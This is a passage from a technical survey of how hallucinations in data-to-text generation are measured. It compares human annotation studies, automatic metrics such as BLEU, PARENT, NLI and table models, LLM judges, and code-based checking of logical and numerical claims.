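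| Model | Errors per text, marked by people | Texts with an error, marked by people | Texts with an error, marked by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.18 | 86% | 94% |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 81% | 93% |
| Zephyr | 2.58 | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.39 | 61% | 76% |

The percentages include the "other" category, so they don't measure only false or unsupported statements. The effect is probably small, since annotators found "other" errors in only 6 to 14 percent of texts, depending on the model. Mistral's higher count partly reflects its longer texts, which averaged 115 tokens compared with 84 for Llama 2.

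Crowdworkers and GPT-4 ranked the models in the same order by number of errors but disagreed about the kinds of error. GPT-4 found incorrect facts in about 80 percent of the open models' texts, while the crowdworkers found them in about half. The crowdworkers more often marked statements that the data could not confirm. It is unclear whose annotations were more accurate, because the researchers had no independent list of the real errors.

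Error rates varied widely with the type of input. Weather forecasts had the most errors, with more than eight per text on average and at least one in over 90 percent of the texts. A forecast condenses several days of measurements into a few sentences about ranges and trends, which leaves many chances for error. Descriptions of Wikidata entities had only 0.11 incorrect facts per text but 1.01 uncheckable ones. Their inputs are short lists of properties, which are easy to copy correctly. Kasner and Dušek suggest that models tend to add information when the input is simple. The request for a paragraph may have encouraged this, since a few properties don't fill one, although the prompt forbade additions.

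An overall hallucination rate does not show this difference. Improving weather forecasts requires making the model read and summarise numbers correctly, while improving entity descriptions mostly requires stopping it from adding information that is not in the input. Some of those additions may well be true. For example, annotators marked "Alabama" as not checkable in a forecast for the town of Mountain Brook, although the town is in Alabama.

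Newer models make far fewer errors on these inputs. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) repeated the test with a language model as the judge, which counted 0.76 errors per weather forecast from GPT-4.1.

Kasner and Dušek had two crowdworkers instead of one mark the errors in 100 of the texts. The correlation between their marks was only 0.36 for individual words, but 0.53 for the number of errors in a text and 0.85 for the average number in each of the five domains. Disagreements partly cancel out over many texts, so the finding that forecasts are harder than entity descriptions is more reliable than the marks on any particular sentence.

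Averaging does not remove errors that many annotators share, and selecting annotators more strictly has not solved this problem. In a 2025 study, Kasner and colleagues collected weather, phone and football data and had four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, write texts from it. They tested 230 crowdworkers and invited only the 50 whose annotations best matched the researchers' own. These annotators marked 2,981 error spans in 1,200 texts, about 2.5 per text, and found no errors in 29 percent of the texts.

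The researchers then examined 108 of the human annotations. They judged 49 correct and four partly correct. In 17 cases the annotator had found a real problem but chosen the wrong category. Another 31 annotations were wrong, and seven were undecidable. Only 45 percent were fully correct, though about 65 percent identified a real problem. The share for all 2,981 spans may be different, especially if the sample gave rare and difficult categories the same weight as common ones. Even so, a text with five marks very probably contains an error, though there may well be none in a text with only one.

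Song and colleagues had three people annotate 240 texts and found high agreement on incorrect facts but much lower agreement on statements that were misleading or not checkable. This fits the argument about missing premises, because annotators can easily agree that a number is wrong, but to agree that a claim is misleading they also need the same idea of what the reader will assume.

### Omissions and additions on WebNLG

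Kasner and Dušek's crowdworkers marked only the generated text. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, had annotators mark the input too. Their study used the WebNLG dataset, where any input fact missing from the text is an error.

Of the 15 systems, three use rules or templates and ten are neural systems trained for the task. All 13 date from the 2020 WebNLG challenge. The other two are large language models, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which received only a prompt. Fifteen annotators each checked 30 pairs of input and output, two from every system, for a total of 450 pairs and 30 per system. They marked omissions in the input triples, and additions and repetitions in the output text.

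The annotators found 622 errors: 306 additions, 289 omissions and 27 repetitions. The table gives omissions and additions per input triple, to account for differences in input length, and the average total number of errors per text.

| Type of system | Number of systems | Omissions per triple | Additions per triple | Errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or templates | 3 | 0.137 | 0.182 | 1.07 |
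| Neural, trained for the task | 10 | 0.224 | 0.206 | 1.43 |
| Prompted language models | 2 | 0.195 | 0.305 | 1.60 |

The clearest difference is that the prompted models tend to add information. GPT-3.5 had 13 omissions, about the same as the rule-based systems, but twice as many additions. This matches the uncheckable claims in the Wikidata descriptions, where the input is also a short list of facts.

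The advantage of rules over trained neural systems is less certain. The system with the fewest errors, 25 in 30 texts, was a neural one from Ohio State University, and the best rule-based system had 27. Two weak neural systems, with 86 and 64 errors, account for much of the difference. Without them, the other eight neural systems average 1.17 errors per text, close to the rule-based systems' average of 1.07. With only 30 texts per system, a few bad outputs can also change the ranking. The result for prompted models comes from only 60 texts by two models that are obsolete.

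The error counts also depend on some unusual marking rules. If a text leaves out a whole triple, such as (ENAIRE, city, Madrid), the annotator marks the subject, the property and the object, so one missing fact counts as three omissions. If a text has "hotel bella sky copenhagen" where the input has "AC Hotel Bella Sky Copenhagen", the annotator marks one omission and one addition, although many readers would not notice a mistake. The scheme has no separate category for contradictions. This explains why even rule-based systems, which cannot invent facts as a neural network can, have so many "additions".

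The rules may also explain one of the paper's main findings, that systems with more omissions also tended to have more additions (a correlation of 0.72 across the 15 systems). Huidrom and colleagues suggest that neural systems may overcompensate for missing content by adding unexpected content. But if annotators count some wrong renderings as both an omission and an addition, the two numbers will rise together even if systems don't overcompensate.

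The systems also left out more when the input came from subject areas that were absent from the WebNLG training data. The omission rate rose from 0.144 per triple in familiar areas to 0.301 in unfamiliar ones, while additions rose only from 0.199 to 0.246. Skipping an unfamiliar property is apparently easier for a trained system than putting it into words. The number of input triples, from one to seven, had no such consistent effect.

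Only one person annotated each pair, so agreement between annotators could not be measured. The basketball study suggests that one careful annotator can miss about 15 percent of errors, and the share missed is probably higher for omissions. In the 2026 machine translation study, agreement between people was low for missing content.

### Descriptions of restaurants and bars

Language models also hallucinate in other kinds of writing, which raises the question of whether structured data make the problem worse. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models answer questions from short passages, summarise news articles, and write overviews of businesses. For the overviews, the input was a JSON record from the review site Yelp, with fields such as opening hours, parking and Wi-Fi, and up to three customer reviews. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related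 field marked hallucinated spans in each response, and a third reviewed the response if the two differed considerably. The first two agreed on 92 percent of the responses and 79 percent of the spans.

Overall, 68.6 percent of the business overviews contained at least one hallucination, compared with 28 to 31 percent of the answers and summaries. The difference appears in every model, all of which date from 2023. The table gives the percentages, calculated from the published counts.

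| Model | Business overviews | Answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 5% | 8% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 86% | 52% | 46% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 95% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 84% | 32% | 22% |
| Mistral, 7B | 93% | 38% | 65% |

The six models hallucinated in an average of 68.6 percent of the overviews, but the two from OpenAI did so in about a quarter and the four open models in 84 percent or more. Larger Llama models did better at answering questions and summarising news, but showed no clear advantage on the business records.

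For every model, the overviews also had the most hallucinated spans per hundred words, so the difference is not explained by their somewhat greater length, which averaged 159 words. Niu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to inconsistent handling of the JSON, especially of times and attributes. Longer inputs did not produce more errors in this task, so the models seem to have trouble interpreting the fields rather than handling the amount of data.

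Part of the difference may come from the rule for empty fields in the records, which have the value "null". If the reservations field was null and a model wrote that the restaurant does not take reservations, the annotators marked a hallucination. Niu and colleagues argue that null means the answer is unknown, because the records normally use "False" or "No" for a negative answer. That is sensible, but the model has to infer this unstated premise, and questions and news articles contain nothing comparable. The annotators gave these cases an extra label, so other researchers can exclude them from the count.

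The annotators also marked plausible additions, such as a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards when the record does not mention payment. These too have an extra label if they may be true. The comparison between tasks is good evidence that the models of 2023 handled structured records worse than ordinary prose. However, the overview task also mixed the record with customers' opinions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure.

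### How far the results can be compared

The published record makes it difficult to conclude from these error rates that one kind of data is harder than another, or that models have improved by some percentage. Schmidtová and colleagues examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, nine of them on data-to-text generation. Only 12 had annotators mark spans of text, while others used yes-or-no labels, rating scales or comparisons between texts. In 18 cases the researchers did not provide their guidelines, and in 27 they gave no figure for agreement between annotators. Only two reported low agreement. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with poor agreement tend to leave it out, possibly because they fear that reviewers will reject the paper.

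The four main studies here are better documented than most, but they still count different things.

| Study | Annotators per text | Unsupported but true statement | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and colleagues | Three, plus a curator | Not an error | Not marked |
| Kasner and Dušek | One (two for 100 texts) | Error | Not marked as such |
| Huidrom and colleagues | One | Error | Marked in the input |
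| Niu and colleagues | Two, with a third if needed | Error, with an extra label | Not marked |

In the league table example, if Maria Lind really coaches Arden, Thomson and colleagues would accept the sentence that names her, and the others would count it as an error. If a text leaves out Elm, only Huidrom and colleagues would mark the omission as an error. The studies also measure agreement differently, with one using a correlation between marked words and another using the percentage of matching spans.

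Two models appear in both QUINTD-1 and RAGTruth, and their results suggest how much a study's design matters. Annotators found errors in 81 percent of Mistral's texts in QUINTD-1 and 93 percent in RAGTruth. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 61 percent and 26 percent. The gap between the models was therefore 20 percentage points in QUINTD-1 and 67 in RAGTruth. The studies used versions of GPT-3.5 that were a few months apart, and their inputs, prompts, categories and annotators also differed. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each difference contributed.

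Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies, because the same annotation rules apply to every system. Findings that recur under different rules are the most convincing. Prompted models added unsupported facts to short lists of properties in both QUINTD-1 and WebNLG, and GPT-3.5 made fewer errors than the small open models in both QUINTD-1 and RAGTruth. Absolute error rates are harder to interpret, and they don't measure how much an error matters to the reader. Thomson and colleagues cite an industry panel which warned that even rare errors can make users lose trust in a system and stop using it. By that standard, it hardly matters whether 60 or 80 percent of a system's texts contain errors, since it would be unusable in either case without someone to check its output.

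## Automatic measures of coverage and faithfulness, and how well they match human judgement

Checking one basketball report by hand cost Thomson and colleagues about $30, which is too much for a developer who wants to compare several versions of a system on hundreds of inputs. Researchers therefore also use automatic measures, or metrics. Some compare the generated text with a human-written one, and others compare it with the data. More recently, many researchers have asked another language model to find the errors. Most of these methods try to estimate one or both of two fractions.

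### Claim precision and coverage

Claim precision is the share of the text's claims that the input supports. Semantic coverage is the share of required input facts that the text expresses.

claim precision = supported claims / all claims in the text

semantic coverage = expressed facts / facts the text should express

Suppose the input has three facts: x is a restaurant, its food is Italian, and it is cheap. The output "x is a cheap Norwegian restaurant" contains three claims, two of which are supported, so its precision is 2/3. It expresses two of the three facts, so its coverage is also 2/3. The word "Norwegian" lowers both scores because it adds a false claim and takes the place of a true one.

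| Output | Claim precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x is a cheap Norwegian restaurant | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| x is a restaurant | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| x is a cheap Italian restaurant with live music and a river view | 3/5 | 3/3 |

A system can reach perfect precision by stating only the facts it is least likely to get wrong, and it can raise its coverage by including everything it might be expected to mention, even guesses. Either change would look like an improvement to someone who measured only the score it raises.

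Real systems can also compare well on faithfulness but less well on coverage. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of systems that wrote short texts from small sets of triples. On DBpedia triples, a system that used GPT-4 had the highest average rating among seven systems for not adding information, but only the fifth highest for not omitting any. Song and colleagues trained a model on the E2E restaurant descriptions, many of which leave facts out. In some of the simpler domains, it made about as few errors as a model trained on WebNLG but covered much less of the input.

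Neither fraction distinguishes contradictions from unsupported additions. "x is a cheap vegetarian restaurant" also scores 2/3 on both, although it might be true. Both fractions depend on how an evaluator divides a text into claims. "Arden won 16 of its 20 matches and leads the league" contains two claims, or three if the number of matches played counts as a separate claim. If Arden did not lead the league, precision would be 1/2 with two claims and 2/3 with three.

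Coverage is harder to define when the writer may choose what to include. Song and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, estimate coverage as a fraction and list up to three missing points. For descriptions of Wikidata entities, every input fact counted. For weather forecasts, phones, hockey games and charts, only content the models judged important counted. The two models' average scores for each system had a correlation above 0.95. This shows that they applied similar standards, but people might have chosen different facts.

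### Comparing the text with a human-written one

BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts the n-grams (sequences of n words) that an output shares with a reference text. For each n from 1 to 4, pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, multiplied by a penalty for short outputs:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where BP = min(1, e^(1 − r/c))

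Here c is the length of the output in words and r is the length of the reference. If the reference is "Arden won 16 of its 20 matches and leads the league" and a system writes 15 instead of 16 but otherwise matches it, the four shares are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 5/8, and BLEU is 0.74. The true sentence "With 16 wins, Arden tops the table" shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so it scores 0. Evaluators normally add up the counts over a whole test set, which avoids such zeros, but the score still depends much more on matching the reference's wording than on getting the numbers right.

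Even so, BLEU has sometimes matched human ratings fairly well. Dušek and Kasner cite a rank correlation of 0.59 on WebNLG outputs from 2017, and 0.73 for METEOR, a similar metric that also accepts synonyms. Systems of that period varied widely in quality, and the weak ones probably got both the words and the facts wrong. Among the newer systems that Sedoc and colleagues evaluated, BLEU correlated much more closely with human ratings of grammar and fluency than with ratings of omissions and additions. They found no positive correlation between BERTScore and human ratings of omissions or additions, although BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings and so should recognise paraphrases better than BLEU. The two metrics ranked the systems in the same order.

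Wiseman and colleagues proposed comparing facts instead of words. The program they used to check RotoWire reports finds each name and number that belong together in a sentence and predicts what kind of record connects them, such as a team's wins. They ran this extractor on both the generated text and the reference and computed three scores:

- Relation generation is the share of the relations extracted from the output that are in the data, which is an estimate of claim precision. Wiseman and colleagues also report how many relations the text contains.
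- Content selection compares the relations in the output with those in the reference, as precision and recall. The recall is a measure of coverage in which the human writer's choices determine what the text should express.
- Content ordering compares the sequences of relations, by counting the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbours that would turn one into the other.

For example, suppose the reference is "Arden won 16 matches, Brook 12 and Elm three" and the output is "Brook won 12 matches, Arden 16 and Elm four". Two of the three relations in the output are in the league table, so relation generation is 2/3. The same two are in the reference, so content selection precision and recall are both 2/3. One swap and one substitution would turn the output's sequence into the reference's, so the ordering score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

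These scores are much easier to interpret than BLEU, but they cover only what the extractor was built to find. "With 12 wins, Brook finished alone in second place" gets a perfect score for relation generation, and so does the sentence about coach Maria Lind. The scores also count the extractor's mistakes as the system's, and each new subject requires a new extractor.

PARENT, a metric from 2019, is a compromise between comparing words and comparing facts. It gives an n-gram in the output full credit if it is in the reference. Otherwise, in the simplest version, the credit is the share of the n-gram's words that occur in the table. With w(g) for that share, the precision for n-grams of one length is

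Pₙ = average over the output's n-grams g of: 1 if g is in the reference, otherwise w(g)

PARENT takes the geometric mean over the four lengths. Its recall combines two parts:

R = R_ref^(1−λ) × R_table^λ

R_ref is the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains, with less weight for those the table does not support. R_table measures how much of the table's content appears in the output, and λ sets the balance between R_ref and R_table. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

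If the reference is "Arden leads the league" and a system writes "Arden won 16 matches", BLEU gives no credit for "16", while PARENT gives full credit because the number is in the table. But PARENT gives "Elm won 16 matches" the same precision, because "Elm" and "16" are both in the table, though in different rows. Onderková adds that a table usually supports many good statements, so any comparison with reference texts penalises a system for choosing a different one from the human writer. In her view, PARENT only partly solves this problem.

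### Comparing the text with the data

Dušek and Kasner use two entailment checks, one for omissions and one for hallucinations, and neither needs a reference text. Their NLI classifier takes only sentences as input, so a template first turns each triple into a sentence. For example, (Blue Spice, area, riverside) becomes "Blue Spice is located in the riverside." If a property has no template, a universal one produces "The area of Blue Spice is riverside." In each check, the classifier gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither, and the text passes only if entailment has the highest probability. A text that passes every check is judged correct, and the lowest entailment probability is the confidence score.

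For the sentence about bringing your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area, the entailment probability is 0.97 for the location and 0.04 for the fact that Blue Spice is a pub. The hallucination check gives 0.11, so the confidence score is 0.04, the lowest of the three. Coverage is 1/2, but the method does not calculate precision because it tests the text as a whole.

The classifier also gave a probability of 0.87 that the sentence contradicts the fact that Blue Spice is a pub. It doesn't, because some pubs admit children. This mistake doesn't affect the result, because the method treats contradiction the same as neither entailment nor contradiction. But it suggests that the classifier would be unreliable for separating contradictions from unsupported additions.

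Dušek and Kasner tested how often their method agreed with other judgements of whether a text was correct. The WebNLG test used 2,230 outputs and the main E2E test used 13,230, according to their *Supplementary Material* (2020).

| Texts | Compared with | Accuracy, specific templates | Accuracy, universal template |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E, outputs of 21 systems | Handwritten checking script | 93% | 87% |
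| E2E, outputs of one system | Expert annotation | 98% | 83% |
| E2E, human-written descriptions | Expert annotation | 70% | 64% |
| WebNLG, outputs of ten systems | Crowdworkers' ratings | 78% | 77% |

The method's accuracy in the main E2E test is 91 percent when it also has to identify the type of error. With or without that requirement, accuracy here means agreement with a script that searches for patterns typical of restaurant descriptions, not agreement with people. The method did much worse on human-written descriptions, which are more varied. Part of the problem was again the word "restaurant", and without that attribute accuracy was 76.5 percent.

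Errors by the script and the crowdworkers also lower the figures. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and concluded that their method was right in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. If the crowdworkers were wrong in 42 percent of all the WebNLG disagreements, and they and the method were right whenever they agreed, the method's accuracy on WebNLG would be about 87 percent instead of 78. The crowdworkers tended to give low scores to accurate texts that were ungrammatical or badly organised.

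The templates are a weak point. With the universal template, almost two thirds of the texts that the method flagged in the single-system E2E test were correct. A template that Dušek and Kasner extracted for nationality, "[subject] was [object]", works for "French" but not for "United States". The classifier also rejected "adult-only" as a way to say that a place is not family-friendly. Long inputs such as the 628 records of a RotoWire game would not fit into this classifier at once.

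NLI classifiers learn mainly from pairs of ordinary sentences, which rarely require anyone to count rows or compare columns. TAPAS (2020) and TAPEX (2022) are models designed for tables. TAPAS receives the row and column number of each cell along with its content. TAPEX first learns to imitate a program that answers database queries, which gives it practice in counting, sorting and comparing. Researchers then train either model on statements about Wikipedia tables that people have labelled as supported or refuted. The score for a system that wrote N statements is the share that the model classifies as supported:

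score = (number of statements with P(supported | table, statement) > 1/2) / N

If each statement makes one claim, this estimates claim precision. In principle, such a model can reject "Brook finished alone in second place", which an extractor of single facts cannot. But the training data have only two labels, so the model has no suitable answer for "Under coach Maria Lind, Arden won 16 matches", which the table neither supports nor refutes.

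TAPAS and TAPEX have matched human judgement poorly on new material. Onderková and colleagues collected human judgements for FreshTab, a benchmark made from recently created Wikipedia tables. The correlation with those judgements was only 0.12 for TAPAS and 0.11 for TAPEX, compared with 0.53 for an LLM judge. In a straight-line fit, each table model therefore accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in human judgements, and the LLM judge for about 28 percent. A faithfulness score that depends only on TAPAS or TAPEX is weak evidence about a current system. One possible reason for the low correlations is that both models learned from older tables and simpler statements than language models now write.

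For knowledge graphs, researchers have tried to improve the NLI approach by training the classifier for the task. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent, in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, estimate precision and recall separately, so that a low score shows whether a system adds or omits too much. Their metric covers English, Russian and five languages with little training data: Breton, Irish, Maltese, Welsh and Xhosa. They report a moderate to strong correlation with human annotators. They also report a fair to moderate correlation with metrics that use reference texts, but this is weaker evidence because those metrics are poor guides to omissions and additions.

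Another way to compare a graph with a text is to train a model that converts each into a list of numbers, a vector, so that matching pairs end up close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the graph vector g and the text vector t:

similarity = (g · t) / (|g| × |t|)

Comparing a vector for the data with a vector for the text is fast and needs no templates. However, the sentence "Elm defeated Arden" contradicts the triple (Arden, defeated, Elm) but contains the same words, so their vectors may be almost as close as those of a correct pair. A single similarity score also can't show whether a fact is missing, added or wrong.

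### Language models that mark errors

An LLM judge needs no reference texts, templates or special training. The evaluator puts the data, the generated text, a list of error categories and guidelines into a prompt. Kasner and colleagues ask the model to give the reason for each annotation before the annotation itself.

Song and colleagues use a similar prompt with Kasner and Dušek's four error categories. They instruct the judge to accept rounded values and small spelling differences, and not to count omissions, so coverage needs a separate prompt. The score is the average number of errors per text. Unlike claim precision, it ignores how many claims a text makes. If two systems each get one claim in ten wrong, the one that writes longer texts gets the worse score.

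The wording of the prompt considerably affects how well a model's error annotations match human ones. Kasner and colleagues compared the error spans marked by Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, with their own annotations. Its F1 was 0.20 with detailed guidelines and 0.11 without them. When they also asked it to reason step by step, it marked only 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, and its F1 fell to 0.09. It often found reasons to accept a real error. Five worked examples helped Llama but made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, slightly worse.

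In the main experiment, the best model judges agreed with crowdworkers about as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other, which is a low standard. The researchers inspected 216 annotations from six models, half of them on data-to-text outputs and half on propaganda in news articles, and judged 49.5 percent fully correct overall and 56.4 percent for the reasoning models. Crowdworkers had reached 45 percent on the data-to-text outputs alone, so the figures are not directly comparable, but neither people nor models were clearly better.

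Some of the models' mistakes came from the guidelines. The models often found a real problem but chose the wrong category, or marked a rounded value as misleading. Other mistakes were misreadings, such as claiming that the data contained no wind speeds when it did. GPT-4o marked a statement about the length of a football match as an error while explaining that the statement agreed with the data.

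Low agreement with people does not prove that a judge is wrong. Even the model annotations the researchers considered correct shared only 24 percent of their characters with crowdworkers' annotations of the same category. The crowdworkers had missed many real errors, classified others differently or marked different words. Correlation with human annotation therefore depends on the quality of both sets of annotations, and even a perfect judge would score well below 1.

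LLM judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini, which also took 22 seconds per text compared with the crowdworkers' 129. Long inputs and stronger models cost more. Song and colleagues spent about $500 judging all their systems with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why a reliable ranking can come from unreliable verdicts

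The most favourable results for LLM judges come from comparisons of whole systems. Sedoc and colleagues had at least two people and four language models rate every text from 1 to 7 for omissions, additions, grammar and fluency. They then ranked six English systems by average score. The rank correlation between people and models was 0.89 for grammar and 0.94 for the other three criteria.

With six systems and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent systems. For omissions, those two systems had average human scores of 5.58 and 5.57, so people hardly distinguished them. The agreement is good, but the systems were fairly easy to rank because the weakest were far behind the rest.

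On individual English texts, most correlations between a model's ratings and the human ratings were only about 0.4 to 0.5. The models also gave higher ratings than people did. For additions, they gave the worst system an average of 5.92, higher than the 5.66 that people gave the best one. They often gave the maximum rating of 7 and produced more ties between systems. A threshold such as "accept any text rated 6 or higher" would therefore have very different effects depending on whether models or people did the rating.

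Human and model ratings differed most noticeably for a system that used only handwritten rules. The models tended to rank it higher than people did for omissions and additions, while both ranked it last for grammar and fluency. Sedoc and colleagues suspect that its clumsy sentences influenced the human ratings of its accuracy, as Dušek and Kasner had found with WebNLG crowdworkers. The original human-written WebNLG texts also received surprisingly low ratings, 5.14 for omissions compared with 5.74 for the rule-based system, although workers had earlier confirmed that these texts contained all the facts. The models' ratings may therefore sometimes have been more accurate than the human ones.

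Song and colleagues compared the errors that GPT-5.1 and three researchers found in outputs from four systems in five domains. The correlation between GPT-5.1's average error counts and the researchers' was above 0.90 for phones, health charts and weather, 0.83 for Wikidata descriptions and 0.73 for ice hockey. With only four systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none of the five does. It is encouraging that all five are positive, but four systems and 12 inputs per domain are too few to support the claim that GPT-5.1 reliably reproduces human rankings.

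Their results also show how agreement changes with the level of detail. The second column of the table gives the correlation between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across 14 systems. The third column gives the agreement among the three researchers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

| Level | Two LLM judges (correlation) | Three researchers (alpha) |
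|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Number of errors in a text | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Average for a system | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The two columns use different statistics and different sets of texts, so comparing them doesn't show whether the models or the people agreed better. The useful comparisons are within each column.

As with Kasner and Dušek's crowdworkers, a judge's random mistakes partly cancel out in the averages, so it can rank systems correctly even if it is often wrong about individual texts. Suppose a judge is right about 70 percent of texts with errors and 70 percent of texts without. System A has errors in 20 percent of its texts and system B in 60 percent. The judge will flag 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38 percent of A's texts and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 percent of B's. With 180 texts from each system, it will rank A above B about 99.9 percent of the time. But only 0.14/0.38,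 or 37 percent, of the texts it flags from A contain an error.

The judge's flag rates are wrong too. They almost double A's true error rate, slightly understate B's, and shrink the gap between the two from 40 percentage points to 16. A correct ranking therefore doesn't show that the reported error rates are right, or that a small difference between two systems is real.

Evaluating more texts does not correct a judge's consistent mistakes. A judge that catches every wrong number but misses false comparisons will favour systems that make false comparisons. In 48 weather forecasts from Song and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 marked 20 statements as not checkable and seven as misleading, while Gemini marked one as not checkable and 57 as misleading. The choice of judge would therefore greatly change what a developer tried to fix.

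Human annotation does not settle that disagreement. Even when scores were averaged per system, agreement among the three specialist researchers (alpha) was 0.81 for incorrect facts but only 0.50 for uncheckable statements and −0.07 for misleading ones. A judge's correlation with their average therefore has little meaning for misleading statements, because the researchers agreed no better than chance on which systems were more misleading.

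Rankings are enough for choosing between two systems, but a developer who wants to block faulty texts, correct them or train a model on the verdicts needs each verdict to be right. Onderková and Dušek argue in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that hallucination is hard to solve partly because no scalable evaluation is reliable enough for such feedback, especially on statements that require inference.

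Some newer work uses automatic verdicts as hints. *XQDT*, a metric from August 2026, compares triples with a text and gives feedback for revising it. The revising model is prompted to check the triples and the text before changing anything, and not to add a fact listed as omitted if the text already contains it. Kasner and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which a language model marks possible errors and a human annotator corrects the marks. They also advise testing any judge on a sample that experts have annotated for the task at hand.

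## Checking logical and numerical claims by running code

The sentence "Corby won 12 matches, twice as many as Dale, which won seven" copies both figures correctly from the league table, but it is false because twice seven is 14. "Dale lost 13 matches and Elm lost 17, so most teams lost more often than they won" also has the right figures, but they describe only two of the five teams. Looking up the numbers would not reveal either mistake, just as it would not for the claim that Brook finished alone in second place. An LLM judge that skips the arithmetic might miss both mistakes too.

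An evaluator can check a generated sentence by turning it into a short calculation in code and running it on the table. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the sentence sounds, and anyone can inspect the code. The weak point is the translation from English into code, which a language model now usually does.

### Inference as a task of its own

Two datasets from 2020 made generating such inferences a task. Chen and colleagues, who built one of them, LogicNLG, argued that fact extractors like the one for RotoWire cannot evaluate the generated sentences. An extractor finds no usable triple in "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico". It extracts (Colombia, medal, 4) from "Colombia has 4 medals in total" but rejects the claim because no cell matches the triple, even though Colombia's one gold and three silver medals add up to four.

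One parser was built to recover the calculation behind each sentence. It linked names and numbers to the table, combined them into many candidate programs, chose the one that seemed to fit the sentence best and ran it. It judged only 60 percent of test sentences correctly, and a natural language inference (NLI) classifier judged 65 percent correctly, when guessing would give 50. Both also accepted far too many generated statements. The highest share judged correct was about 45 percent with the parser and 76 percent with the classifier, compared with just over 20 percent with human judges.

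Another test checked whether the generator gave true statements a higher probability than false ones. Workers created the false versions by making a minimal change that reversed the logic of a true statement, such as replacing "more" with "less". The best model gave the true version the higher probability in 66 percent of cases.

*Logic2Text* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) supplies the calculation along with the table. Its dataset pairs each of 10,753 descriptions of Wikipedia tables with a logical form, a small program that expresses the description's claim. The descriptions cover seven types of inference, shown here with the league table.

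| Type | Statement | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Three teams won more than ten matches. | Keep the rows with over ten wins and count them. |
| Superlative | Arden has the most wins. | Find the row with the highest number of wins. |
| Ordinal | Dale has the second-fewest wins. | Sort the rows by wins and take the second from the bottom. |
| Comparative | Dale won four more matches than Elm. | Subtract Elm's wins from Dale's. |
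| Aggregation | The teams won ten matches on average. | Add up the wins and divide by five. |
| Unique | Elm is the only team with fewer than five wins. | Check that exactly one row has under five wins. |
| Majority | Most teams won more than ten matches. | Check whether over half the rows have more than ten wins. |

In the notation of the dataset, the first statement becomes:

```
eq { count { filter_greater { all_rows ; wins ; 10 } } ; 3 } = true
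```

The innermost part keeps the rows with more than ten wins, the next part counts them, and `eq` checks whether the count equals three. The researchers ran every logical form and discarded those that did not evaluate to true. They also had workers confirm that each form matched its sentence, since a form can be true but mean something different from the sentence.

GPT-2, trained on these pairs, wrote factually correct sentences 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 20.2 percent for the best LogicNLG model, which had only the table. The logical form already contained the conclusion and GPT-2 only had to put it into words, so this result does not show that it had learned to reason. It still expressed the form's exact meaning in only 73 percent of a smaller sample, so a correct calculation doesn't guarantee a correct sentence.

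Newer models still tend to avoid difficult inferences. Onderková let models choose which operation to apply to recent Wikipedia tables. The models strongly favored simple restatements and used rankings and comparisons less than human writers did. When models choose what to state, their accuracy therefore partly reflects how easy the statements are.

### What "all", "some", "no" and "most" require

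In formal semantics, quantifiers such as "all" and "most" express a relation between two sets. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the rows of a table. The first set, R, contains the rows that the sentence is about. The second, S, contains the rows that have the property the sentence ascribes. Below, #X is the number of rows in X.

| Quantifier | Condition | True example from the league table |
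|---|---|---|
| All R are S | R ⊆ S | All teams won at least three matches. |
| Some R are S | R ∩ S ≠ ∅ | Some teams lost more than 15 matches. |
| No R are S | R ∩ S = ∅ | No team won every match. |
| Most R are S | #(R ∩ S) > #R / 2 | Most teams won more than half their matches. |
| Exactly n R are S | #(R ∩ S) = n | Exactly two teams won 12 matches. |

For "most teams won more than half their matches", R is all five teams. Each played 20 matches, so S is the teams with more than ten wins: Arden, Brook and Corby. Three is more than half of five, so the sentence is true. A few lines of Python can check it:

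```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("league.csv")
matches = df["wins"] + df["losses"]
won_over_half = df["wins"] > matches / 2
print(won_over_half.sum() > len(df) / 2)   # 3 > 2.5, so True
```

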